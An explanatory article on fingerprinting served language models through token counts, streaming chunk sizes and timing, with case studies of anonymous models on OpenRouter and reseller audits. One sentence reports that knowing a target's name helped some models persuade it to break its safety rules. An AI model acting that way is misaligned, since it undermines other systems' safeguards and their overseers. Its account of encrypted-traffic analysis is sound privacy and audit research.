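# How token counts, token lengths and response timing reveal which language model is answering

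## What a served model gives away, and to whom

Most people who use a large language model, a program that continues text, reach it over the internet while it runs on a company's servers. The service chooses what name to show for the model, and that name may be wrong or missing. Apart from its wording, the answer still carries signs of which model produced it: how many tokens the service counts in a text, how long each piece of the answer is as it streams in, and how the pieces are spaced in time. Security researchers call a leak through sizes, counts or timing, rather than through content, a side channel.

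### From prompt to screen

When a program sends a question to a commercial model through its API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another), a tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single symbol. Each tokenizer has a fixed rule and vocabulary, and developers often use the same one for a whole family of models. One tokenizer might cut a sentence into eleven tokens and another into thirteen, so the number of tokens in a question depends on who built the model.

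The model then produces one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) defines the inter-token time as $\Delta t_i = t_{i+1} - t_i$, where $t_i$ is the moment token $i$ appears. According to the paper, this time depends on the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the hardware it runs on.

Most chat services stream the answer as the model generates it. The server converts tokens to text and sends the text in small messages, often as Server-Sent Events, a format for pushing updates over an open web connection. In the test set-up of *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the server sent each decoded chunk of text as its own event. Commercial services vary much more. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) estimated about one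 token per event for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, six for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, nearly 18 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These figures are rough because they are based on the same average of 4.52 characters per token for every model.

Encryption comes next. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, scrambles the content of each message but does little to its length. McDonald and Bar Or put the relation as

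$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If the wrapping around the text is constant too, an event that carries "category" is five bytes longer than one that carries "cat", and it is still five bytes longer after encryption. (Ciphers that work in fixed blocks round the size up and blur this. The stream-type ciphers in modern TLS do not.)

The network adds a delay. In the notation of Alhazbi and colleagues, a packet that leaves at $t_i$ arrives at $t_i + l + \epsilon_i$, where $l$ is the latency of the route and $\epsilon_i$ the jitter, its random variation. If each packet holds one token and $l$ stays steady, the gap between two arrivals is

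$$\Delta t_i + (\epsilon_{i+1} - \epsilon_i).$$

If the route is stable, network latency cancels out of the timing measurement, so a server on another continent is no harder to time than one next door, but jitter spoils the measurement. When the answer is complete, the provider usually reports the number of input and output tokens because it charges by the token.

"Batching" has two meanings, distinguished below as "request batching" and "token grouping". In request batching, a server processes many users' requests together on one accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic. Other users' requests then affect the timing of each answer but not the size of its messages. In token grouping, which McDonald and Bar Or call "token batching", the server puts several tokens of one answer into one message. For example, tokens of three, five and two characters become a single block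 of ten characters, which hides the two time intervals between them. A service can do both at once, and an outsider who sees uneven timing cannot easily tell which is responsible.

### Three observers and their reasons

Who can use these signs depends on where along the path a person stands.

| Observer | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Paying API client | Text, token counts, boundaries between streamed chunks, arrival times | Anything behind the interface |
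| On-path observer | Size, time and direction of each encrypted packet | Text, token counts |
| Other party to a conversation | Finished messages | Token counts, chunk boundaries, inter-token times |

The paying client sees the most and has two common reasons to identify the model. First, developers sometimes release a model for public trial under a code name, as with Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha in 2026, and users want to know whose it is. Second, clients want to check that they are getting the model they pay for. Resellers and relays offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. According to *KBF* (2026), the relay decides which upstream endpoint (the address that answers a call) serves each request, so the buyer has to trust the relay's claim about which model is answering.

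*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often unofficial services misstate which model they serve. The team found 17 such services behind the experiments of 187 academic papers and closely audited three of them, covering 24 endpoints. They relied mainly on LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. The team also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three of which served the advertised model and three of which did not. It wrongly flagged the correctly labelled endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 correctly labelled endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven, although the 3% figure comes from a small test with only three advertised models.

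Zhang and colleagues also looked at response times and token counts, which any client can see. For each endpoint and each of two benchmarks, they compared the spread of both measures with the spread on the official service. Response times varied more than twice as much as the official ones in 35.42% of the 48 comparisons, and token counts did in 20.83%. Another 20.83% of the token-count comparisons showed clearly less variation than the official service, which may mean that somebody upstream was cutting answers short. These figures show that an endpoint behaves differently from the official service, but, as Zhang and colleagues note, they don't identify the model behind it.

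A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes this from replacing the model for all requests and lists it among the cases that existing audits handle badly. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals it. Its method looks for individual answers that remain improbable for the advertised model whatever the sampling settings. Across 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.069. With a tenth of the traffic replaced, its chance of detection was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The method needs only the returned text, whereas token counts come from the reseller, who could falsify them. It is therefore an alternative to side channels as well as a complement.

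An on-path observer, such as an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, sees much less because they can record encrypted traffic but not read it. Pouryousef and colleagues represent this traffic as a list of triples $(t_i, s_i, d_i)$, the time, size and direction of each packet, and assume that the observer cannot see internet addresses. Real observers usually can, and if a packet is going to a model developer's own server, its address identifies the developer without a classifier. Traffic analysis can still help to distinguish between the models at that address, and a cloud platform may host models from several developers. In McDonald and Bar Or's measurements, for example, Microsoft hosts both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

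Response timing matters most when a relay sits between the customer and the provider, because the customer then sees only the relay's address. In the scenario Alhazbi and colleagues study, an operator claims to offer its own state-of-the-art model but forwards every prompt to an established provider, resells the answers at a higher price, and blocks any question about the model's identity. The customer tries to identify the model as an on-path observer would, by timing the packets on their own connection and running a classifier trained on the timing of known models. The scenario assumes that the operator will not disturb the timing, since users would notice the worse service. That assumption is doubtful, because a relay that grouped tokens into larger chunks would remove part of the signal, and people already put up with chunky output from several large providers.

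A person or program that bargains with a company's automated agent by e-mail or chat may receive only the text of finished messages, with no bill and no stream. The delay before a message combines generation time with any other steps the agent's owner has added, such as database look-ups or human approval of the reply, so it is weak evidence about tokens.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) suggests why a negotiator would care which model is on the other side. In its method, a language model receives the rules and history of the bargaining and simulates the opponent's answers, so that an agent can rehearse before it replies. A party who knew that the opponent's agent ran on a particular public model could rehearse against that model, though without the opponent's private instructions. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, measured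 the effect of knowing a model's identity in other settings. Models that explained mathematics problems to a weaker model raised its accuracy by up to 10% when they knew its name. Knowing the target's name also helped some models persuade it to break its safety rules.

Text alone can be enough to identify a model when there are few candidates. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had one model hold ordinary conversations with agents built on six known models, then trained a classifier on word sequences and habits of style. The classifier named the right model 98% of the time from a few turns, and could separate two sizes of the same family. Choi and colleagues tested models with no special training on a harder version of the task, in which they saw a single reply and chose a family from a list. Accuracy averaged 33.8% when the target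 was older than the guesser's training data, and 14.9% when it was newer. The two results are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that labelled examples of each candidate account for much of the classifier's accuracy.

### Four answers of rising precision

"Which model is this?" has at least four kinds of answer. The least precise is the tokenizer family, meaning all models that share a tokenizer. Next is the model family, such as GPT or Gemini, and then the exact model, with its size and version. The most precise is the serving system, meaning the model together with its hardware, inference software, streaming format and settings.

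Of the eleven endpoints that failed the audit of resellers, four matched a model from a different family. Two of these were sold as GPT-5 but answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven matched another model from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash, or DeepSeek's ordinary chat model in place of its reasoning model. A check of the model family alone would have passed all seven. Even a match to the exact model did not guarantee the official service's accuracy. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet their accuracy on a set of medical examination questions averaged 36.95%, against 83.82% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had switched off or sharply cut the model's allowance for reasoning before it answers.

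Some signs identify a model more precisely than others. A token count is direct evidence about the tokenizer but only indirect evidence about anything narrower, such as the exact model. Because many models may share a tokenizer, a count is better at ruling out a claim than confirming one. Even a mismatch may not rule out a claim, because a service may add hidden text to the prompt, which raises the count.

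Researchers disagree somewhat over what response timing identifies. Alhazbi and colleagues set out to show that the rhythm is inherent to the model, while Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the signature in their traffic to the deployed serving system. The second interpretation seems safer because the same model runs at different speeds on different hardware. A provider that changes its equipment may therefore change the fingerprint without changing the model, which makes it harder to identify the model from timing.

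### What an accuracy figure means

Almost every accuracy figure in this field comes from a closed-world test, in which the unknown model is always one the classifier was trained on. The baseline for these figures is the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing. That is 10% with ten equally likely models and about 17% with six, as in White and colleagues' experiment.

Plain accuracy misleads when some models turn up more often than others. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It takes the share of each model's responses that the classifier got right (the recall) and averages those shares over all $C$ models:

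$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FN_i}.$$

Here $TP_i$ counts the responses of model $i$ that the classifier identified correctly, and $FN_i$ counts those it attributed to another model. The F1 score also penalises wrongly attributing other models' responses to a model. It combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of responses attributed to a model that came from it, as $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all models.

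If a classifier tested on 100 responses, 90 from model A and 10 from model B, labels 81 of A's and 6 of B's correctly, its plain accuracy is 87%. Its recall is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, against a chance level of 50%. It labels 15 responses B, the 6 correct ones and 9 of A's, so its precision for B is 0.4 and its F1 for B is 0.48. Its F1 for A is about 0.93, which makes its macro-F1 about 0.70. A classifier that always answers A would have a higher plain accuracy, 90%, but a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%.

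In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), a classifier that identified AI agents from encrypted traffic reached a macro-F1 of 0.8244 in a closed-world test. Most agents scored above 0.85 individually, but a minority that the classifier often confused lowered the average. An observer trying to identify one of those agents would do worse than the average suggests.

None of these measures covers a model from outside the list. A classifier trained on ten models will name one of them when shown an eleventh, unless its builders gave it a way to abstain. That may be tolerable for a reseller's customer who has a few suspects in mind, but someone examining an unreleased model under a code name is probably looking at one the classifier wasn't trained on.

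## Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha: naming anonymous models by counting tokens

An unreleased model is not on any list of known models, but its tokenizer is often already public, because developers tend to keep one tokenizer through several generations of models and many publish it. Paying clients can see how many tokens the service counted in each prompt, and can look for a published tokenizer that gives the same counts. This method worked in February and August 2026 on two models that appeared without an owner's name on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models through one interface.

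Other models had launched there anonymously before. Quasar Alpha turned out to be GPT-4.1 and Sherlock Alpha to be Grok 4.1 Fast, according to the blog post *GLM-5* (2026). A company that withholds its name can see how people use a model before deciding what to say about it. It also gets about a week of free publicity, as The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* points out.

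### Subtracting the hidden text

The service puts the client's text into a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next, and often adds a system prompt containing its own instructions. The reported token count includes the client's text, the template and any system prompt.

Subtracting one token count from another removes the effect of the hidden text. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) gives an invented example. Suppose the prompt "Hello" is counted as 2,014 tokens, almost all of them hidden text, and "Hello elephant" is counted as 2,018. The extra word added four tokens. The client can rule out a tokenizer with a single token for "elephant", because it would have added only one. A tokenizer that splits the word into "ele", "p", "h" and "ant" would match the count.

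In symbols, let $T(x)$ be the number of tokens in the client's text $x$ and $h$ the number in the hidden text. The service reports

$$N(x) = h + T(x).$$

Let $b$ be a fixed base prompt and $s$ the probe, the string under test. Then

$$N(bs) - N(b) = T(bs) - T(b),$$

and $h$ drops out, whether it is ten tokens or two thousand. The client does this for each probe, runs the same texts through every candidate tokenizer on their own computer, and counts how many of the differences agree. Where a developer doesn't publish its tokenizer, the client can only compare with counts from that developer's own service.

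The difference can vary from the probe's own token count because a tokenizer may merge characters across the join. For example, if a tokenizer groups digits in threes, "1" and "123" are each one token, so adding the probe "23" to the base "1" doesn't increase the count. A careful client therefore calculates $T(bs) - T(b)$ for each candidate instead of tokenizing $s$ alone. The subtraction also assumes that the hidden text stays the same from call to call, which may not hold if the system prompt includes the current time. Sending the base prompt several times can show whether its count changes.

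### Strings on which tokenizers disagree

Most probes that come to mind are useless for telling models apart. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. Common English words and programming patterns are frequent in every developer's sample, so most tokenizers split them the same way. If all the candidates give the same count for a string, the service's count can't help identify the model.

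Tokenizers differ more on text where developers made different choices or used different samples. Some cut long numbers into single digits and others into groups. Emoji and less common scripts may have tokens of their own, or the tokenizer may have to assemble them from fragments. The best probes are often the special markers that a developer adds to its own vocabulary for the chat template. If a tokenizer has that marker, it comes out as one token, and if not, the tokenizer spells it out like any other odd string of punctuation and letters. (This works only if the server treats a marker typed by a user as a marker. Some servers may strip it or break it up for security.)

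The 17 strings that davedean sent to Pony Alpha show how much the choice matters. He compared its counts with four public tokenizers: GLM-4 from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai; Qwen2.5 from Alibaba; DeepSeek-V3; and Meta's Llama 3. All four gave the same count for six of the strings, among them "Hello, world!" and a sentence about a quick brown fox. The other eleven carried all the information:

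| Probe | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a short Python function | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Three emoji (llama, horse, unicorn) | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A web address | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| End-of-text marker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
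| Marker that opens a turn, then "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Chinese sentence about language models | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepSeek's beginning-of-sentence marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| GLM's pair of control markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

On all 17 strings, GLM-4 scored 16, Qwen2.5 scored 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 scored 10 each. Every candidate got the same six strings right, which makes the lower scores look like a partial resemblance. On the other 11 strings, GLM-4 scored 10, Qwen2.5 scored 5, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 scored 4 each.

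Either of two probes would have been enough to choose among these four models. The fifteen-digit number came to nine tokens for both Pony Alpha and GLM-4. Qwen2.5 used fifteen, one per digit, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 used five, as groups of three digits would give. GLM's control markers also separated GLM-4 from the other three, but DeepSeek's marker could rule out only DeepSeek-V3.

### Pony Alpha and the emoji that did not match

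Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. According to *GLM-5*, people guessed that it was DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a Claude model. The post also lists clues unrelated to token counts: under certain prompts the model called itself GLM, its style resembled that of earlier GLM models, and 2026 is the Year of the Horse.

GLM-4 failed only on the emoji string, seven tokens against nine. A tokenizer always splits the same text into the same tokens, so a single repeatable mismatch shows that two vocabularies are not identical, however many other strings match. Read strictly, davedean's table rules out all four candidates.

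He took the mismatch as a sign that Zhipu had updated the tokenizer slightly, which would make Pony Alpha a new generation and not just GLM-4 with more training. That is a reasonable but slightly convenient guess, since a perfect match would also have counted as evidence for Zhipu. The counts are at least consistent with a small update. If GLM-4 builds each of the three emoji from three tokens, a revised vocabulary with one new token for a whole emoji would give 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. An unrelated tokenizer would be unlikely to differ from GLM-4 on only one string in 17, and only slightly on that one.

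davedean used release timing to get from "a tokenizer very similar to GLM-4's" to "GLM-5". He says his token-counting method identifies a tokenizer family and could not tell a GLM-4.8 from a GLM-5. OpenAI and Anthropic had just released new models, so he thought it unlikely that either was behind another, and people expected GLM-5 that month. The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s* recounts that Zhipu confirmed, five days after the model appeared, that it was part of the GLM-5 system.

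### Ox Alpha and the larger tests

Ox Alpha came out on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and could take in about a million tokens at once. Guesses about its owner included Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*.

The token counts again pointed to Zhipu. The research firm CTGT published its result on 24 August, two days before Zhipu commented. According to The Next Web, CTGT used eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and isolated Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and all eleven matched the GLM-5 vocabulary. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* cites a 22 August report by the site Explainx.ai that 30 out of 30 probes had matched.

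An invented example gives a rough idea of how much eleven probes can prove. Suppose that an unrelated vocabulary agrees with the model's own on half of all possible probes, and an older version of the model's vocabulary agrees on nine in ten. Eleven probes drawn at random would all fit the unrelated vocabulary about once in 2,000 draws, and the older version almost one time in three. CTGT chose its probes deliberately, so its odds were different and probably better. Still, a short list of probes is good evidence of a model's family but weak evidence of its generation, unless the tester knows where the generations differ.

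Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026), a browser company's summary of an article that Turner published on 25 August, gives results for another 50 strings. Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of GLM-5.3 on all 50, Xiaomi's MiMo on 18, Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi on 9 each. These numbers are third-hand, since Turner collected other people's measurements without rerunning them and Tabbit could not recheck his article. They fit the other results, though, and show again that a raw score means little by itself. A DeepSeek tokenizer matched 59% of davedean's strings and 18% of these, probably mostly because the second list had fewer strings for which all tokenizers give the same count.

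Some developers had compared raw counts directly, and IBTimes Australia says that these were nearly identical to those of GLM-5.3, apart from what looked like a standard wrapper. If two services share a tokenizer and differ only in their hidden text, the gap between their raw counts is the same for every prompt, whereas with different tokenizers it varies. A constant gap is therefore evidence of a shared vocabulary, even before the hidden text's tokens are subtracted.

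On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was its model and released it as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

### Siblings with the same vocabulary

Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3's token counts on every string, but it was GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate product that uses the same tokenizer. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* compares Flash with another close relative, GLM-5.2. Flash has 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion in use at any moment, while GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, with 40 billion in use. Flash also has a different attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) and a built-in component for images and video. Token counts on text reveal none of these differences.

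According to Tabbit's summary, Turner's article got closer by counting video tokens. A model that accepts video turns each clip into a number of tokens that depends on the rules of its vision component, and a client can measure that number by subtraction, as it can for a word. Ox Alpha and GLM-5V-Turbo, an existing GLM model for images and video, gave the same token counts for four clips: 296, 296, 884 and 1,064. Four clips is a small sample, and two of them had the same count.

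The published specifications then ruled out both known relatives. GLM-5.3 accepted only text. GLM-5V-Turbo accepted images and video but could take in only 200,000 tokens, a fifth of Ox Alpha's limit. This suggested that Ox Alpha was an unreleased model of the same family, which turned out to be correct. Turner identified the family but did not name a specific product.

Telling apart models from the same family matters more when checking a reseller than when identifying an anonymous model. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, accurate token counts from a few calls would have exposed the GLM models sold as GPT-5, but would probably have missed most of the swaps within a family.

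To separate siblings, a client has to look at what the model writes. Bruckner (2026) argues in *One Token Is Enough* that very short answers suffice. His fingerprint uses the distribution of single-token outputs, so it doesn't need token probabilities, which many services withhold. Two models with the same vocabulary can still differ in how often they choose each token because of their training.

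### Whose server, and whose model

A matching vocabulary shows that a model uses a certain tokenizer, but not who trained the model or who runs it. Zhipu publishes its tokenizers and the weights (the trained parameters) of many GLM models, and anyone may build on them. If Microsoft had trained a GLM-5 model further, the result would normally have kept the vocabulary, because changing it in a finished model is troublesome, and so would have matched all eleven of CTGT's probes.

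The evidence about who operated Ox Alpha came from its error messages. Server software generally rejects a malformed request before the model does any work, so the wording of the rejection depends on who wrote the server. According to The Next Web, GLM models hosted by Z.ai answer some bad requests with a distinctive error message about incorrect role information (the role marks whether a message comes from the user or the model). Ox Alpha returned the same message. Turner's article also reported that Ox Alpha's errors 1210 and 1214 matched those from the public GLM-5.3 service byte for byte.

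This evidence and the token counts support each other. Somebody who borrowed the GLM vocabulary would have no reason to reproduce Z.ai's error codes. A cloud company could host another firm's model behind its own server software, but that model would not normally share the cloud company's latest vocabulary. The remaining possibility, that Z.ai was hosting an outsider's GLM derivative, was conceivable but rather contrived.

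Other clues were weaker. CTGT found that the service capped temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, at 1.0. The Next Web says that this rules out Google, OpenAI and xAI, but that holds only if the operator kept its usual limit, which an operator trying to stay anonymous could easily change. Some developers also noticed "dirty token" errors, but these resembled known behaviour of both Qwen and GLM.

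Even error messages identify only some server along the route. Netcraft (2026) found websites that used the model's name and passed visitors' questions on to it. On 26 August one of these sites was Google's first result for the model. The sites stopped working once the OpenRouter listing closed, which Netcraft took as strong evidence that they had no connection to the developer. A visitor who correctly identified the model behind such a site would still not have known who was reading the questions on the way.

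CTGT also found that Ox Alpha's system prompt instructed the model not to reveal where it came from. This instruction can change what the model writes about itself, but not how tokens are counted, because the server's software does the counting. The instruction adds a few tokens to $h$, which the subtraction removes.

### Hunter Alpha, which was not DeepSeek

The popular answer was wrong for Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter between those two cases, on 11 March 2026. It was described as having a trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. A week later, Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) reported that developers were divided over whether it was DeepSeek V4 or Zhipu's GLM-6.

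The case for DeepSeek was based on similarities. The model's specifications matched what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek V4. When Reuters tested the model, it gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. In NDTV's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, the engineer Daniel Dewhurst called the model's reasoning style "probably the strongest signal", since style is hard to disguise.

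On 18 March Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, claimed the model. Its MiMo team, led by former DeepSeek researcher Luo Fuli, described Hunter Alpha as an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, and OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page now has a notice saying the same. The resemblance that Dewhurst noticed may therefore have been real, but due to shared people and methods rather than shared ownership. That is speculation, but it illustrates why style is a poor guide to who owns a model.

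Before Xiaomi spoke, Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4. He cited differences from DeepSeek's existing systems in "token-related behaviour and architectural patterns". He was right, but a mismatch with the old DeepSeek vocabulary only made V4 less likely. DeepSeek might have changed its tokenizer for the unreleased model, as Zhipu seems to have done after GLM-4.

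It is unclear whether anyone's token counts had pointed to Xiaomi by then. CraftRigs (2026) says that the community had started to work out the answer through token matching, while AlgeriaTech (2026) says that people analysed the tokenizer and nobody guessed Xiaomi. Both are secondary accounts and are hard to reconcile, though they may describe different people. Token counts can identify a model's owner only if the tester includes that owner's vocabulary among the candidates, and few people had a reason to try Xiaomi's MiMo when DeepSeek and Zhipu were the favourites.

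The method has one advantage in that situation over classifiers that must always name a model from their list, because the tester can see when no candidate matches. If the best candidate scores only 20 out of 50, for example, that is a clear sign that the right vocabulary is missing.

### Counts the client cannot trust

This method assumes that the reported number is the model's own count. But an aggregator that sells many models might recount every text with one standard tokenizer so that customers can compare prices. Every model it sells would then seem to have the same vocabulary.

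The client can test for such normalised counts by sending the probes to a known model through the same aggregator. If the model's counts match its published tokenizer, the aggregator is passing on the real numbers, at least for that model. Pony Alpha's results also suggest that its counts were not normalised. Its service counted GLM's control markers as two tokens, where the other three tokenizers produced six or eight, and an aggregator is unlikely to use a Zhipu tokenizer as its standard for every model.

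A reseller may also inflate token counts to charge more. If it adds a fixed amount to each call, the subtraction removes the surcharge together with the hidden text. If it adds a percentage, every difference grows by the same factor. With a 20% surcharge, a 200-token probe would be reported as 240 tokens. On a four-token probe, rounding could hide the surcharge or make it look like a different vocabulary. Long probes are therefore better for finding this kind of fraud, and all of them should show about the same ratio of reported to expected tokens.

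Falsified counts are harder to catch, and quite easy to produce. A reseller that advertises one model and serves another can run each prompt through the advertised model's public tokenizer and report that number. The subtraction will then match the advertised model on every probe. Token counts are therefore much less useful against a reseller who expects the test than against a careless one who passes on whatever count the real model's server returns.

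A client can check the reported token count against the model's behaviour, because most services let the client cap the length of an answer in tokens. If the client asks the model to copy a known string and sets the cap to ten, the place where the copy stops shows how much text ten tokens cover. A reseller who forges only the reported numbers will fail this test, provided the cap reaches the real model unchanged. The test is harder to use on models that reason before answering, because hidden reasoning may use up the cap before any copying starts. Ox Alpha was such a model, and users could not switch its reasoning off.

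An anonymous developer could also falsify its token counts, and a free preview would be a convenient time to do it because no bill depends on them. Nobody has reported that Zhipu tried this with either of its models. Padding hides the length of messages from eavesdroppers but doesn't change the reported counts, so it would not have prevented identification by token count.

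## Closed tokenizers: chunk boundaries and under-trained tokens

The people who identified Zhipu's two models relied on a vocabulary that anyone could download. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it did not publish the tokenizer, so nobody outside the company could calculate how many tokens a text should produce. Outsiders have worked around this by watching how an answer streams, using the developer's token-counting service, or looking for strings that the model cannot repeat.

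### Rebuilding a vocabulary from streamed text

*The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024) infers Claude's token boundaries by asking it to repeat a string and recording the piece of text in each streamed event. To test whether the pieces were just whole words, Rando and Tramèr used "asdfasdfasdf", which has no spaces and which OpenAI's tokenizer splits into several tokens. Claude's copy also arrived in several pieces. When they capped the length of the answer, Claude wrote "as" with a cap of one token and "asdf" with a cap of two, which was consistent with the streamed pieces.

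The billed token count gave a further check. The API always reported three more tokens than there were pieces in the stream, and the extra three may be start and end markers. For the sentence "Security by obscurity is not a good idea.", the stream had ten pieces, with "obscurity" split into "obsc" and "urity", and the API reported 13 tokens.

Chunk boundaries give much more information about a tokenizer than a token count does. A string of $n$ characters can be divided in $2^{n-1}$ ways, but its token count can take only $n$ values. The twelve characters of "asdfasdfasdf" have 2,048 possible divisions and twelve possible counts. Real tokenizers would not produce most of those divisions, but the advantage is still large. A tokenizer that cut "obscurity" into "obs" and "curity" would give the same count as Claude's, but the stream would show a different boundary.

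Rando and Tramèr's program saved each new piece to a file, and they invited users to send in their files for them to merge into one vocabulary. That vocabulary can only contain tokens from texts that someone has paid to have Claude repeat, so a tester who wants to recognise Claude has to pay to have it repeat the unusual strings on which tokenizers differ.

The method also failed on text that ended in spaces or line breaks. The stream merged a line break with the token after it, although experiments with the length cap suggested that these were two tokens. Claude sometimes copied a text wrongly, so the program compared each copy with the original and marked the unreliable ones. The stream shows how the model splits a string when writing it, but the tokenizer may split the same string differently when the model reads it. If the vocabulary contains "asdf" as well as "as" and "df", the model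 can write "asdf" as one token or two, though training should make one way far more common. Rando and Tramèr thought their result was probably close to the real tokenizer but could not say how close.

All of this depends on the server sending one token per event. A year later, McDonald and Bar Or estimated about six tokens per event for Claude 3 Haiku, the default model in Rando and Tramèr's program. If that estimate is roughly right, Anthropic had changed how it grouped the output while the model stayed the same, and the stream no longer showed single tokens. In principle, a client could still find the boundaries by raising the length cap one token at a time. A ten-token sentence would take ten calls and 55 output tokens in total.

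### Counts from the developer's own endpoint

Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a free service that counts the input tokens in a message with the tokenizer of whichever Claude model the client names. The service doesn't show where one token ends and the next begins. Someone who suspects that an anonymous service runs Claude can send the same probes to both and compare the differences in token counts, much as davedean compared Pony Alpha with public tokenizers. In May 2026 Anthropic called the count an estimate that might differ slightly from actual use. An error of a token or two could spoil a short probe, though it would hardly matter on a long one.

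The reference counts hold only until the developer changes the tokenizer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer in April 2026 and said that the same input would produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison, a software developer, ran one long system prompt through the counting endpoint and got 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. For a 30-page PDF that was mostly text, the ratio was only 1.08. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, used over a million requests from OpenRouter customers who had switched versions to estimate that token counts rose by 32–45%.

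A well-chosen probe distinguishes the two versions much better than ordinary text does. iter.ca (2026) sent 80,000 copies of the letter "x", which the new tokenizer counted as 80,011 tokens. The old tokenizer grouped the letters in fours, which would give about 20,000. A run of "c" would have worked less well, because both tokenizers group it in pairs.

This probe can catch a reseller who advertises Opus 4.7 and passes on the counts of an older Claude model. But the change that makes the probe work also made every earlier reference count misleading. If Anthropic had put Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter under a code name, a tester with saved Opus 4.6 counts would have found mismatches on many probes and might well have ruled out Anthropic. The endpoint would not have helped, because it counts tokens only for models that a client can name. Anthropic promises counts only for active models, so a tester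 may need to have saved a retired model's counts in advance.

*ctok* (2026), a software package from Sander Land's GitHub account, preserves such counts by rebuilding the vocabulary from the endpoint's answers. For example, the word "the" counts as 12 tokens on Opus 4.7. Eleven of these belong to the frame that Anthropic puts around every message, so "the" must be a single token. The run of "x" has the same eleven extra tokens. *ctok* lists 15,283 pieces found in this way for Opus 4.7 and 48,813 for the older tokenizer. It counts a new text by looking for the fewest listed pieces that cover it. Across 962,054 texts in 350 languages, its counts matched the endpoint's on all but one text for the older tokenizer and on every text for the newer one. Those texts had also helped to choose the pieces, but *ctok* was also right for both tokenizers on all 250 programming documents in a separate set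 that had not. It cannot recover the real boundaries when two divisions of a text have the same number of pieces.

A tester can easily miss a change, as *ctok*'s figures for "hello, world" show. The split for Opus 4.7 follows from its total of 15 and the vocabulary it shares with Opus 4.8.

| Claude models | Tokens in the text | Tokens in the frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
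| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 and several later models | 4 | 6 | 10 |

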